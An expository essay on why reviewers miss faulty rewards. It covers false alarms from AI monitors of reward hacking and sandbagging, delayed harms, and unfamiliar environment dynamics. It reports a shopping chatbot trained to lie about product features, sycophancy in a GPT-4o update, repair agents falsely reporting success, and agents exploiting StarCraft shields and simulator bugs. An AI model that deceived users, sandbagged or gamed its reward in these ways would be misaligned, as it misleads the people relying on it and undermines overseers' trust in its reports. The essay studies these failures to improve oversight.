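Software can check every run instead of a few hundred, so a rare event is less likely to fall outside the sample. But when bad runs are rare, most of the software's flags can be false. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 runs are bad, and that a monitor flags 98 percent of the bad runs and 5 percent of the sound ones. It flags 98 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about one in six of its 593 flags is correct. At 15 minutes per flag, people would need 148 hours to review them all, including 124 hours on sound runs.

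AI monitors have reached roughly these rates in tests. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that GPT-5 caught 98 percent of reward hacking. It also reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The underlying study appears to be *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), in which Hall and Thompson found that, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the strongest monitors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80 percent of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). Catching 98 percent of bad runs with a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce that ratio of 3,000 to 2,000 if about 3 percent of runs were bad.

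Hall and Thompson used records that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected from agents working on software and research tasks. METR's own best monitors had caught 80 to 90 percent of misbehaviour at the same false alarm rate. These hit rates cover only cases that people already knew about. METR found its unprompted examples of reward hacking partly through odd scores and words such as "cheating" in the records, and produced the sandbagging examples by instructing models to sandbag. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, so a monitor might catch a smaller share of subtler misbehaviour.

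When a problem is rare, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a detector for runs in which an agent gives the right answer without doing the work. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs with a planted answer that the agent's work did not support, and 2 of 45 runs in which the agent's code had produced the answer. One model, GPT-Sol, took such shortcuts on half of its runs. At that rate, about 95 percent of the flags from a detector this accurate would be correct. If shortcuts occurred in only 1 percent of runs, about 18 percent of its flags would be correct.

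Ordinary use seems closer to the second case. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent. At that rate, a monitor that catches 98 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sessions would raise 686 flags per 10,000 sessions, of which 196 would be real.

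A second monitor could check the flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 96 of the 98 real cases in the original example and only 25 of the 495 false ones. Two AI models are unlikely to be that independent, because whatever makes a sound run look suspicious to one may do the same to the other. Even a single monitor should weaken the prevalence effect, because one in six of the cases people review would be bad, instead of one in 100.

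Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The estimate comes from correcting the share of flagged runs, f, for the monitor's hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{f - F}{H - F}$$

In the example, f is 5.93 percent, and the formula returns the correct 1 percent. But when bad cases are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can throw the estimate off badly. If the team believed the rate was 5.5 percent when it was really 5, the estimate would fall to under half a percent. To measure a rare problem this way, a team has to know its monitor's false alarm rate very precisely, which means checking a large number of sound runs by hand.

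### Looking for rare cases on purpose

Reviewers can often create a rare situation instead of waiting for it. The probability of a rare failure is the chance that its trigger occurs, multiplied by the chance that the agent then behaves badly:

$$p = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{bad} \mid \text{trigger})$$

Suppose a child runs into the road in one drive out of 10,000, and the car handles this badly one time in five. The failure occurs once in 50,000 drives, and a reviewer would need about 150,000 ordinary drives for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A reviewer who stages the child's appearance in a simulator needs only 14 drives for the same chance. Staging also makes failures common, so the person watching is less likely to overlook them.

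To test for a rare failure by staging its trigger, the reviewer has to be able to name the trigger, reproduce it faithfully and recognise good handling. If the trigger is a child in the road, naming it and recognising good handling are easy, but how faithfully it can be reproduced depends on the simulator. Crashes are even easier to test, because the reward rule includes a penalty for them that the reviewer can check by arithmetic. To judge how much a failure matters, and not just whether it exists, the reviewer also needs to know how often the trigger occurs in the real world.

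Searching existing records requires less knowledge of what triggers a failure, as long as the failure leaves a trace the reviewer can look for. METR's search for odd scores works for reward hacking because a successful hack usually raises the score. It would work less well for events that don't affect the reward. For example, if a delivery robot breaks a parcel once in 1,000 trips and its reward has no term for damage, the score for that trip looks normal. METR also searched its existing runs for unprompted sandbagging and found none. This result limits how common sandbagging can be only to the extent that the search would have recognised it.

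Software that proposes new environments can find some triggers that nobody has named, but it can't find one that its simulator leaves out, as Alice's simulator might have left out lava. To find those, reviewers have to rely on ordinary runs in realistic conditions, and even 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100.

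## Delayed consequences: effects that come after the review

A reviewer can examine a bad run and see nothing wrong because the harm hasn't happened yet. *Delay* is the time between an action and the first visible sign of its effect. Whether a delay hides an error depends on the review window, which is the time span and the part of the record that the reviewer examines. A reviewer who looks at a single week of results will miss an effect that takes a month to appear, but the same delay matters little in a review of a full year.

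A task can involve many decisions and very little delay, as with the heating controller that sets a valve every minute. A single decision can also take a long time to go wrong. Suppose an AI system chooses the sealant for a roof, and its reward counts only the cost and whether the job finishes on time. It picks a cheap sealant, and the roof starts to leak a year later.

When a reward's harmful effects are delayed, reviewers can miss them early on and have trouble tracing them to the reward later. If the building firm reviews the system a month after the job, the roof is still dry. After two years, the leak is on record, but the reviewer may blame a storm or the roofers.

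Some simple arithmetic shows how much a review window can lose. If the system's decisions are spread evenly over a window of W days, and each takes d days to show its effect, the share of decisions whose effects appear before the window closes is:

$$\text{share visible} = 1 - \frac{d}{W} \quad (\text{or zero if } d \geq W)$$

If the review covers a 30-day window, the reviewer sees the effects of two thirds of the decisions made during it when the delay is 10 days, and none when the delay is 30 days or more. If the system was already working before the window opened, leaks from older roofs will also appear, but the record won't include the decisions that caused them.

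Someone who reads the reward rule can check, without waiting, whether any term measures what happens after the job is finished. But discounting can make a reward faulty even if it includes such a term. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 100 points for a leak, and the cheap sealant earns 5 points for saving money. With daily steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a leak after 365 days shrinks to 100 × 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 points, so the agent would choose the cheap sealant even if it were certain to leak.

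### The Beer Distribution Game

Most of the evidence on how people cope with delay comes from experiments in which they manage a simulated system. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) used the Beer Distribution Game, in which teams of four run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week the players fill incoming orders and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer but not delivered costs $1.

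Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players are not allowed to talk to each other.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, after discarding most of the 48 games played because of bookkeeping errors. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman had tuned by simulation and that used only information the players had. Weekly customer demand rose by four cases, but the factories' weekly orders rose from four cases to an average peak of 32. Players typically ran out of beer and then, some weeks later, had far too much.

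The main reason was that players neglected beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman estimated that they took only 34 percent of it into account on average. Suppose a player is 30 cases short and orders 20 a week to close the gap. If deliveries take three weeks and the player ignores what is on the way, they will have ordered 60 cases before the first 20 arrive. One factory manager who behaved much like this had orders that peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases.

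After each game, the players sketched what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew a rise followed by a fall, and they blamed this imaginary swing for their results. Few suggested their own orders were the cause, and some refused to believe the real figures.

The sketches are the part of the experiment most like a review, because the players were explaining a finished record. They suggest that people look for causes that are close in time to the effect and outside their own decisions. However, three of the four players on each team had never seen customer demand and had to guess it from the orders they received, which did fluctuate.

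### Practice and better information

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) tested whether people do worse when delays are longer, as we would expect if delay causes such mistakes. Nine students each managed an inventory under 13 conditions. Production added to stock, but it also raised or lowered future sales. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and whether it arrived immediately, two periods later, or four periods later. Stronger side effects led to worse results, but longer delays made no measurable difference.

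The null result is weak evidence that delay is harmless, because nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect, the students knew the length of each delay, and only the side effect was late. Diehl and Sterman later found that longer delays worsened performance, as did stronger feedback (*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, 1995). The psychologist Berndt Brehmer also found that delay worsened performance in simulations where participants directed firefighting units and received the units' reports late.

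Practice helped Diehl's students, whose scores improved significantly over the 13 rounds. It helped less in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, where participants repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market. They still performed poorly, especially when their decisions strongly affected the market, and experience did not reduce that difference.

Better information has not removed the errors either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone in a version of the beer game how customer demand would vary, but orders still swung more widely the further up the chain a player was. Letting players see each other's inventories reduced the swings somewhat but did not eliminate them. In Sterman's (1989) *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, each participant managed investment in a simulated economy alone,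 with complete information and no time limit. These participants also failed to allow for decisions that had not yet taken effect.

People may even know about the problem and still be unable to deal with it. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), the reasons participants recorded for their decisions showed that they were aware of what made the task complex, but they couldn't cope with that complexity effectively under either of the two feedback formats.

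Reviewers should at least be able to learn from delayed effects if they know how long the delay is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated four kinds of learner dividing up a resource. All four found the best division when they judged the delay correctly. When they misjudged it, they learned much more slowly, and many wandered between options or settled on a worse one. A reviewer would have the same difficulty if they judged this month's decisions by this month's results when the effects take six months to appear.

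The people in these experiments were controlling a system, not auditing a reward. The findings apply to reviewers only if they make the same mistakes when reading a record that players make when acting on one. Reviewers can take their time and search for earlier decisions by date, so they may do better. But the players knew exactly what they had ordered and when, while a reviewer has to work this out for an agent that may have made thousands of decisions. It seems likely that reviewers also lose track of delayed causes, but these experiments didn't measure how often.

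### Rating advice before the outcome is known

People who rate a language model's answers usually do so before anyone has acted on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer asks questions and then buys one or none of them. Buying a product without the feature has a true utility of −1, and buying nothing has 0. Buying a suitable product has a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

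Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest chatbot claims that the cheapest television has it. If the customer is 90 percent convinced, then when they rate the conversation they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but it is actually worth −1.

Liang and colleagues call the value that a person expects at the time of rating the *foresight value*, and the value based on simulated outcomes the *hindsight value*. In simplified form:

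$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here U(s) is how well things turn out for the customer if the true situation is s. In the foresight value, s comes from b, the customer's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can change by lying, while in the hindsight value it comes from P, a simulator's predictions, which don't depend on what the chatbot said. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not it gives good advice.

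In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what happens after the customer's decision, and the rater sees that outcome before giving a rating. During training, another language model took the place of the customers and raters. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both.

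Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated outcomes. All participants rated their chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
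|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the first row would have called the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so even looking at individual conversations would not have shown which customers it had misled.

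The study provides direct evidence that people's ratings can miss a harm that comes later, but delay was only part of the cause. The participants also couldn't see the products' features, and a customer with a specification sheet would have caught the lie before buying. The delay was short, since participants learned the outcome in the same session, but it mattered because they had already given their ratings.

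### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

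Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on small groups of users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not test for it. The company gave the favourable evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

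By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Delay is a plausible reason for the faulty reward. A user can give a thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, while the harm from an impulsive decision may take weeks to appear. The A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, as well as side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they had some of the same weakness. Running them for longer might not have helped much without a measure of how users fared afterwards.

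But delay doesn't explain why OpenAI released the update. The flattery was visible in the answers themselves, and some testers had sensed that something was wrong before any long-term harm could occur. OpenAI could have stopped the release by testing for sycophancy or giving the testers' doubts more weight. It has since said the release was the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when measures such as A/B tests look good.

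The fault was also hard to trace because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI said only that each may have contributed. The combination would have made the fault hard to trace even if the effects had been immediate.

### Repairs that hold only until the check

A software repair can pass a check and fail soon afterwards. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 20 tasks that involved repairing live software systems, such as a workplace chat service. After an agent declared the system fixed, the checks measured the service's performance under continuing traffic for another 180 seconds and tested whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault.

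In 782 of the 1,948 failures (40 percent), the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not last. Some of these runs also failed for other reasons. A reward based on whether the repair was in place at the moment of declaration would be the same for temporary and lasting repairs, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer lasting ones, especially if temporary ones were quicker.

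Fu and colleagues also built an impossible version of one task, in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test succeeded in the brief interval before the fault came back. On the normal version, all 17 runs fixed the fault and reported it correctly. The agents that gave false reports were overconfident and had not seen the fault return, so a reviewer reading their records would have found a successful test and no sign of dishonesty.

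It is hard to tell how many of the temporary repairs in the main experiment were deliberate shortcuts. Fu and colleagues had four AI models judge the runs for reward hacking. Among runs that all four scored, the share each model flagged as at least suspicious ranged from 15 to 68 percent. No human reviewers checked repairs in the study, so it shows how a short window can hide a failure, but not how often people would choose a window that is too short.

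### Waiting longer

A longer review can catch later effects, but a system already in use may keep making bad decisions while reviewers wait. If the roofing system chooses the sealant for 100 roofs a week, it will have made about 5,200 decisions by the time the first roof leaks. The system may also be replaced before the review ends. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a year-long review of one version would have ended after several newer versions were released. The result could still be useful if later versions were trained on the same reward.

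Waiting also gives other causes time to act. Suppose that 1 percent of sound roofs develop a leak each month for reasons unrelated to the sealant. About 1 percent will have leaked after one month and 11 percent after a year. Suppose also that the cheap sealant adds five percentage points to the total. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the firm would need about 210 roofs with each sealant if the extra leaks appeared in the first month, but about 750 if they appeared only after a year. Without a comparison group of roofs with the better sealant, the firm might not notice the extra leaks.

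People or agents may also change the system during the wait. In *Incident-Arena*, agents that had made every correct repair and then left the system alone passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that made further changes. Harder or messier runs may have prompted more changes, so the gap doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures. But Fu and colleagues found cases where agents undid a successful repair, for example by raising a limit too far after they had corrected it.

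Reviewers can sometimes trigger a delayed consequence early. The checks in *Incident-Arena* restarted services on purpose, so nobody had to wait for a restart that might have come weeks later. A building firm could similarly expose a sealant to a year's worth of heat and rain in a test chamber. As with staging a rare event, the reviewer has to know which conditions to create.

Simulated hindsight is more flexible, because a language model can describe an outcome that nobody could stage. However, the shopping simulator only had to predict whether a product met a stated requirement, and the answer was in the product's description. Predicting how someone's life will go after they take advice about a divorce is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need to be adapted when consequences unfold over many stages. A simulator can also leave out a harm that its developers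 never considered, and the rater would then approve the advice with more confidence than before.

Their argument that the simulator can be inaccurate also has a limit, because the chatbot can still gain by steering customers towards choices that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. It gains nothing by misleading customers about the outcome, since the simulator ignores what it said. But if the simulator overestimates how long cheap sealant lasts, a chatbot trained on its predictions will learn to recommend cheap sealant. Developers could look for such errors by comparing simulated outcomes with real ones in older cases, once enough time has passed for the real outcomes to be known.

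## Unfamiliar dynamics: when reviewers mispredict the environment

A person who overestimates how long cheap sealant lasts may approve a reward that favours it, even after reading the whole reward rule. The *dynamics* of a task are how its environment responds to actions, given formally by the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. They are *unfamiliar* to the extent that a reviewer's estimates of these probabilities differ from the true values.

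Reviewers can mispredict the environment even when they see everything and know the reward. Someone may watch a car on a snowy road from every angle, know that the reward penalises crashes, and still misjudge how far the car will slide when it brakes. A camera that doesn't show the road and a penalty the reviewer doesn't know about are separate problems.

### Two buttons

*Expectation Alignment* includes this gap in its definition of a misspecified reward. Users start with expectations about which states the agent should visit or avoid. Each expectation limits how often a policy may visit certain states, with later visits counting for less. An unsafe state might have a limit of zero.

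Users then choose a reward by imagining what the agent will do with it. A reward is *human-sufficient* if, in the environment as the user imagines it, every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet all the expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one of the best policies for it breaks an expectation in the real environment. Someone who predicts a reward's effects by reading it can check only whether it is human-sufficient.

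In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. Suppose the user believes button A is safe, when the safe button is really B. Let a and b be the rewards for pressing A and B.

| Reward | What the user predicts | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | The agent presses A and is safe | The agent presses A and is unsafe |
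| b > a | The agent presses B and is unsafe | The agent presses B and is safe |
| a = b | The agent may press either, so it may be unsafe | The agent may press either, so it may be unsafe |

No choice of a and b both looks right to the user and guarantees the safe outcome. If the user had to review one reward that favours A and another that favours B, they would approve the faulty one and flag the sound one, for a hit rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100 percent. Pressing a button once would help the user judge the rewards correctly, but reading them more carefully wouldn't.

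This problem arises only because the reward scores button presses. If the designer could instead give a point for reaching the safe state, the reward would look right to the user, and an agent with an accurate model of the buttons would press B to earn the point. Rewarding outcomes instead of actions therefore keeps some of the designer's false beliefs out of the reward.

An agent may reach the right outcome by a route that its user thought impossible. The tests in *Expectation Alignment* used five kinds of grid world and rewards that depended only on states. The simulated users held false beliefs about things like where the puddles were or which doors the robot could use. In one kind of grid, they didn't know that the robot could take a moving walkway.

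The paper's software used the reward and the user's beliefs to list states that the user might want the robot to visit or avoid. When it couldn't satisfy the whole list, it asked about particular states. It needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of grid (up to 144 cells). A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison favored the new software, because it started with an exact copy of the user's false beliefs and the simplified version lacked the probabilistic inference that the original method relies on.

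False beliefs can also explain why a designer leaves something out. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and pass through the centre, but doesn't ask for this because every route they can imagine includes it. The agent then plans an underground trip by metro. A reviewer who also didn't know about the metro would see nothing missing from the request.

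Tulli and colleagues' proposed remedy is again to ask about specific places, since people can often recognise a goal they would not think to list. In three of their four kinds of 8×8 grid, choosing the questions well cut the average number needed from 11.6 to 3.2. These users were simulated too, and the researchers name user studies as a next step.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, came closer to testing the idea on people. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. All three groups then compared pairs of driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other left more room for mistakes.

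Among 138 respondents, those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The study shows that beliefs about a system can change how people judge the same footage. But it changed beliefs about the car's skill, not about how the road responds, and it included no reward error to find. No published study seems to have given reviewers false beliefs about an environment and counted how many reward errors they missed.

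Reviewers can reduce the effect of false beliefs by comparing runs that end in the same state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated a person who thinks a robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the grid. Software could still work out the person's goal from their choices between paths. It learned faster when both paths ended in the same place, probably because any mistake about what happens next then applies equally to both.

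### Shields that grow back

A single fact about the environment can change what a reward encourages. In StarCraft II, the shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, gave Dharna and colleagues a first-hand account of how agents exploited this. The reward counted lost hit points as well as lost shield points, yet the agents passed up chances to eliminate enemy Protoss units and let their shields recover in order to damage them again.

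The rule looks safe to anyone who overlooks that shields recover. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 hit points, each point of damage earns 1 point of reward, and winning earns another 200. If shields never recover, an agent can earn at most 350, and only by winning. If they do recover, an agent can earn 500 without winning by stripping the shield ten times.

Samvelyan does not say whether the designers had thought about recovering shields. They may well have known that shields recover, since this is an ordinary feature of a popular game. If so, they overlooked how it would affect the reward, much as a reader of the CoastRunners score could overlook the effect of reappearing targets. A reviewer can know a fact about an environment and still leave it out when predicting what an agent will do.

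Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, offer a reason for this. Even people who know the real dynamics perfectly may find it too hard to plan with them, so they plan with a simpler version. Besides reading the game's manual, then, reviewers would have to go through its rules one at a time and ask whether each one lets the agent collect the same reward again.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

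Bugs in a simulator are undocumented. They are faults of the environment rather than the reward, but a person reading the reward will miss them for the same reason. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly scores candidate designs and makes altered copies of the best ones. The score therefore acts as the reward. The table lists three of these cases and two from Dharna and colleagues. The jumping creature exploited a faulty score rather than a bug, but its designer had also mispredicted what simulated bodies could do.

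| Task | What the designers assumed | What the system exploited | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a landing aircraft gently | The simulator could calculate any force | Enormous forces overflowed the computer's number format and sometimes counted as zero | Nearly perfect scores almost at once |
| Move a soft robot across the ground | Simulating small bodies in longer time steps would do no harm | Tiny bodies sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out | Robots that vibrated across the floor |
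| Jump as high as possible | The block that starts lowest can rise far only if the creature jumps | A creature shaped like a pole with a heavy head tipped over and swung its foot into the air | Scores almost ten times better, then a somersault |
| Win StarCraft II battles | The learning agents would stay in control of their units | Units that left a certain area came under the control of the game's own, fairly competent AI | Rising rewards, then units running off |
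| Build a circuit that produces a steady signal | The signal would come from the circuit | The circuit picked up radio waves from nearby computers | A nearly perfect score, then an unsteady signal on an oscilloscope |

In all five cases, someone reading the scoring rule would have needed a fact that the rule did not contain to spot the problem. "Minimise the stress on the aircraft and pilot" is a sensible aim, and nothing in it suggests that a large enough force would count as zero. The behaviour was much easier to judge, because a viewer can see that a robot is vibrating across the floor without understanding time steps.

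Unfamiliar dynamics therefore tend to make an error hard to spot by reading the reward function, but the resulting behaviour often looks strange enough to reveal it to people who watch the agents. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft benchmark, recalls that the researchers saw rewards going up and thought training was going as planned. They found the problem only when they looked at what the agents were doing.

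Reviewers can notice that something is strange without tracing it to the right cause. Robert Feldt, who ran the aircraft experiment in 1997, had expected evolution to take many generations, so the early success made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, then turned to the simulator. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, physicists asked a computer scientist to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while the computer scientist's team questioned the physicists' energy model, which had allowed it.

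### Move 37

Strange behaviour isn't always an error, so reviewers can't simply flag whatever surprises them. One example comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, a move called a shoulder hit. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth.

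David Silver, who was there with DeepMind, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake by the operator. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague who knew Go well was explaining the game to the others and paused when he saw the move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers that they were unsure of its purpose for the next hour or two. The move turned out to be brilliant, AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now regard the idea as reasonable.

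Move 37 looked at least as wrong to the people watching as an agent that lets its enemy recover, and both behaviours earned high reward. The cases differ in how far people could trust that reward. In Go, winning under the rules is the whole objective, so a move that helps to win is good however odd it looks. The StarCraft benchmark, however, rewarded damage, which was only a proxy for winning battles.

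When the reward is less trustworthy than the result of a Go game, reviewers can work out how the strange behaviour earns its reward, then remove that advantage and see whether the behaviour still works. If a soft robot moves by sinking into the floor, it should stop moving when the simulator uses shorter time steps, whereas a truly better way of walking should still work. Running the agent in the real environment is a stricter version of the same test. In an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which Dharna and colleagues describe, an agent learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found a way of moving that made the monsters' fireballs fizzle out, which isn't possible in the game itself.

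Neither test would catch the StarCraft agents that farmed shields, because shields recover in the real game too. To catch them, the reviewer has to check whether the agents are winning, which is the intended objective.

Strangeness should also become a weaker sign of error as agents improve. Suppose a weak agent shows 50 kinds of strange behaviour and 40 of them are exploits. If a stronger agent has the same 40 exploits and 160 good strategies that people don't yet understand, only one strange behaviour in five is an exploit. Reviewers would have to investigate five cases, on average, to find each exploit, and they might reasonably start to assume that a strange behaviour is a good strategy.

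### How wrong people's predictions can be

People often mispredict even simple physical systems. Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move.

Their own experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The 12 participants crashed often and seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. The researchers then looked for a version of the physics in which the same key presses would have been closer to ideal, and found one that ran more slowly than the real game.

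To check this, they had software infer where each player was trying to go under the imagined physics, then choose the thruster that would take the craft there under the real physics. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. The software did not use a reward for landing, so the improvement suggests that the imagined physics partly captured what the players expected to happen.

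The players' own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how little of the problem came from misunderstanding the goal. These are the averages without help:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 |

On average, players leaned slightly towards agreeing that they understood the physics, although they seldom landed where they should. Reviewers may also not realize that their predictions are poor, and would then have no reason to test them.

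The experiment can't fully separate false beliefs from slow reactions. A player who understands gravity but presses the keys too late would also do better in a slower game. Reviewers have time to think, so slow reactions wouldn't be a problem for them. But the players saw the result of every key press within moments, while a reviewer who only reads a reward gets no such correction.

In simulations, judges' false beliefs about an agent have hurt its performance even without time pressure. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents in a grid with cliffs, using preferences from a simulated judge. An agent with perfect control earned an average of 7.92 when the judge knew its control was perfect, but only 3.49 when the judge thought it moved at random a tenth of the time. However, when the agent really did move at random a tenth of the time, it did better with a judge who thought its control was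 perfect than with one who knew the truth.

### What experts catch

If false beliefs cause the problem, people who know the environment well should find more errors. The recorded cases suggest that they do, at least when they can look at results. Marc Schoenauer used simulated evolution to infer underground rock structure from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved structures scored high on a standard geological criterion, which delighted the experimenters. But an expert who examined them saw chaotic heaps of angular rock and said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

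The physicists in the carbon project knew their field but still did not write a sound score in advance. They had tested their energy model well and recognised at once that atoms can't all sit in the same place, but had not thought to rule it out. After they fixed the model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues conclude that experts often fail to exclude a solution because it is too ridiculous to occur to them.

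These are anecdotes, and few studies have measured how much expertise helps. The spreadsheet studies gave mixed results, and they tested experience with spreadsheets, not with the businesses the spreadsheets described.

In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and three of them picked the better reward every time from the rewards alone. These three were also faster without the alignment score and chart than with them. All 11 worked with reinforcement learning, so working in the field can't by itself explain why these three did so much better than the rest, and the study does not identify the reason. No study seems to have compared how many reward errors people find in familiar and unfamiliar environments.

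Familiarity may also make errors harder to see, because experts see what they expect. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave a broken sorting routine to a program that repairs faulty software. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired routine passed by always returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order. No human programmer would have submitted that repair, so people who had spent years reading human programmers' work had little reason to test for it.

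Poker professionals made the opposite mistake and dismissed a good strategy. They had long avoided bets many times larger than the pot because they associated them with weak players. In 2017, such bets helped a program called Libratus beat some of the best players in the world, even though those players received a record of all its hands at the end of each day.

In both cases, knowledge of how people usually behave misled the experts. Knowing more about what an environment allows, by contrast, should help. A StarCraft player knows that Protoss shields recover, which would help them find the error in the reward. But they are also used to playing to win, and nobody wins by waiting for shields to recover, so they might not look for the error. A reviewer who has studied the game's rules but seldom watched people play might do better than a champion, although nobody has tested this.

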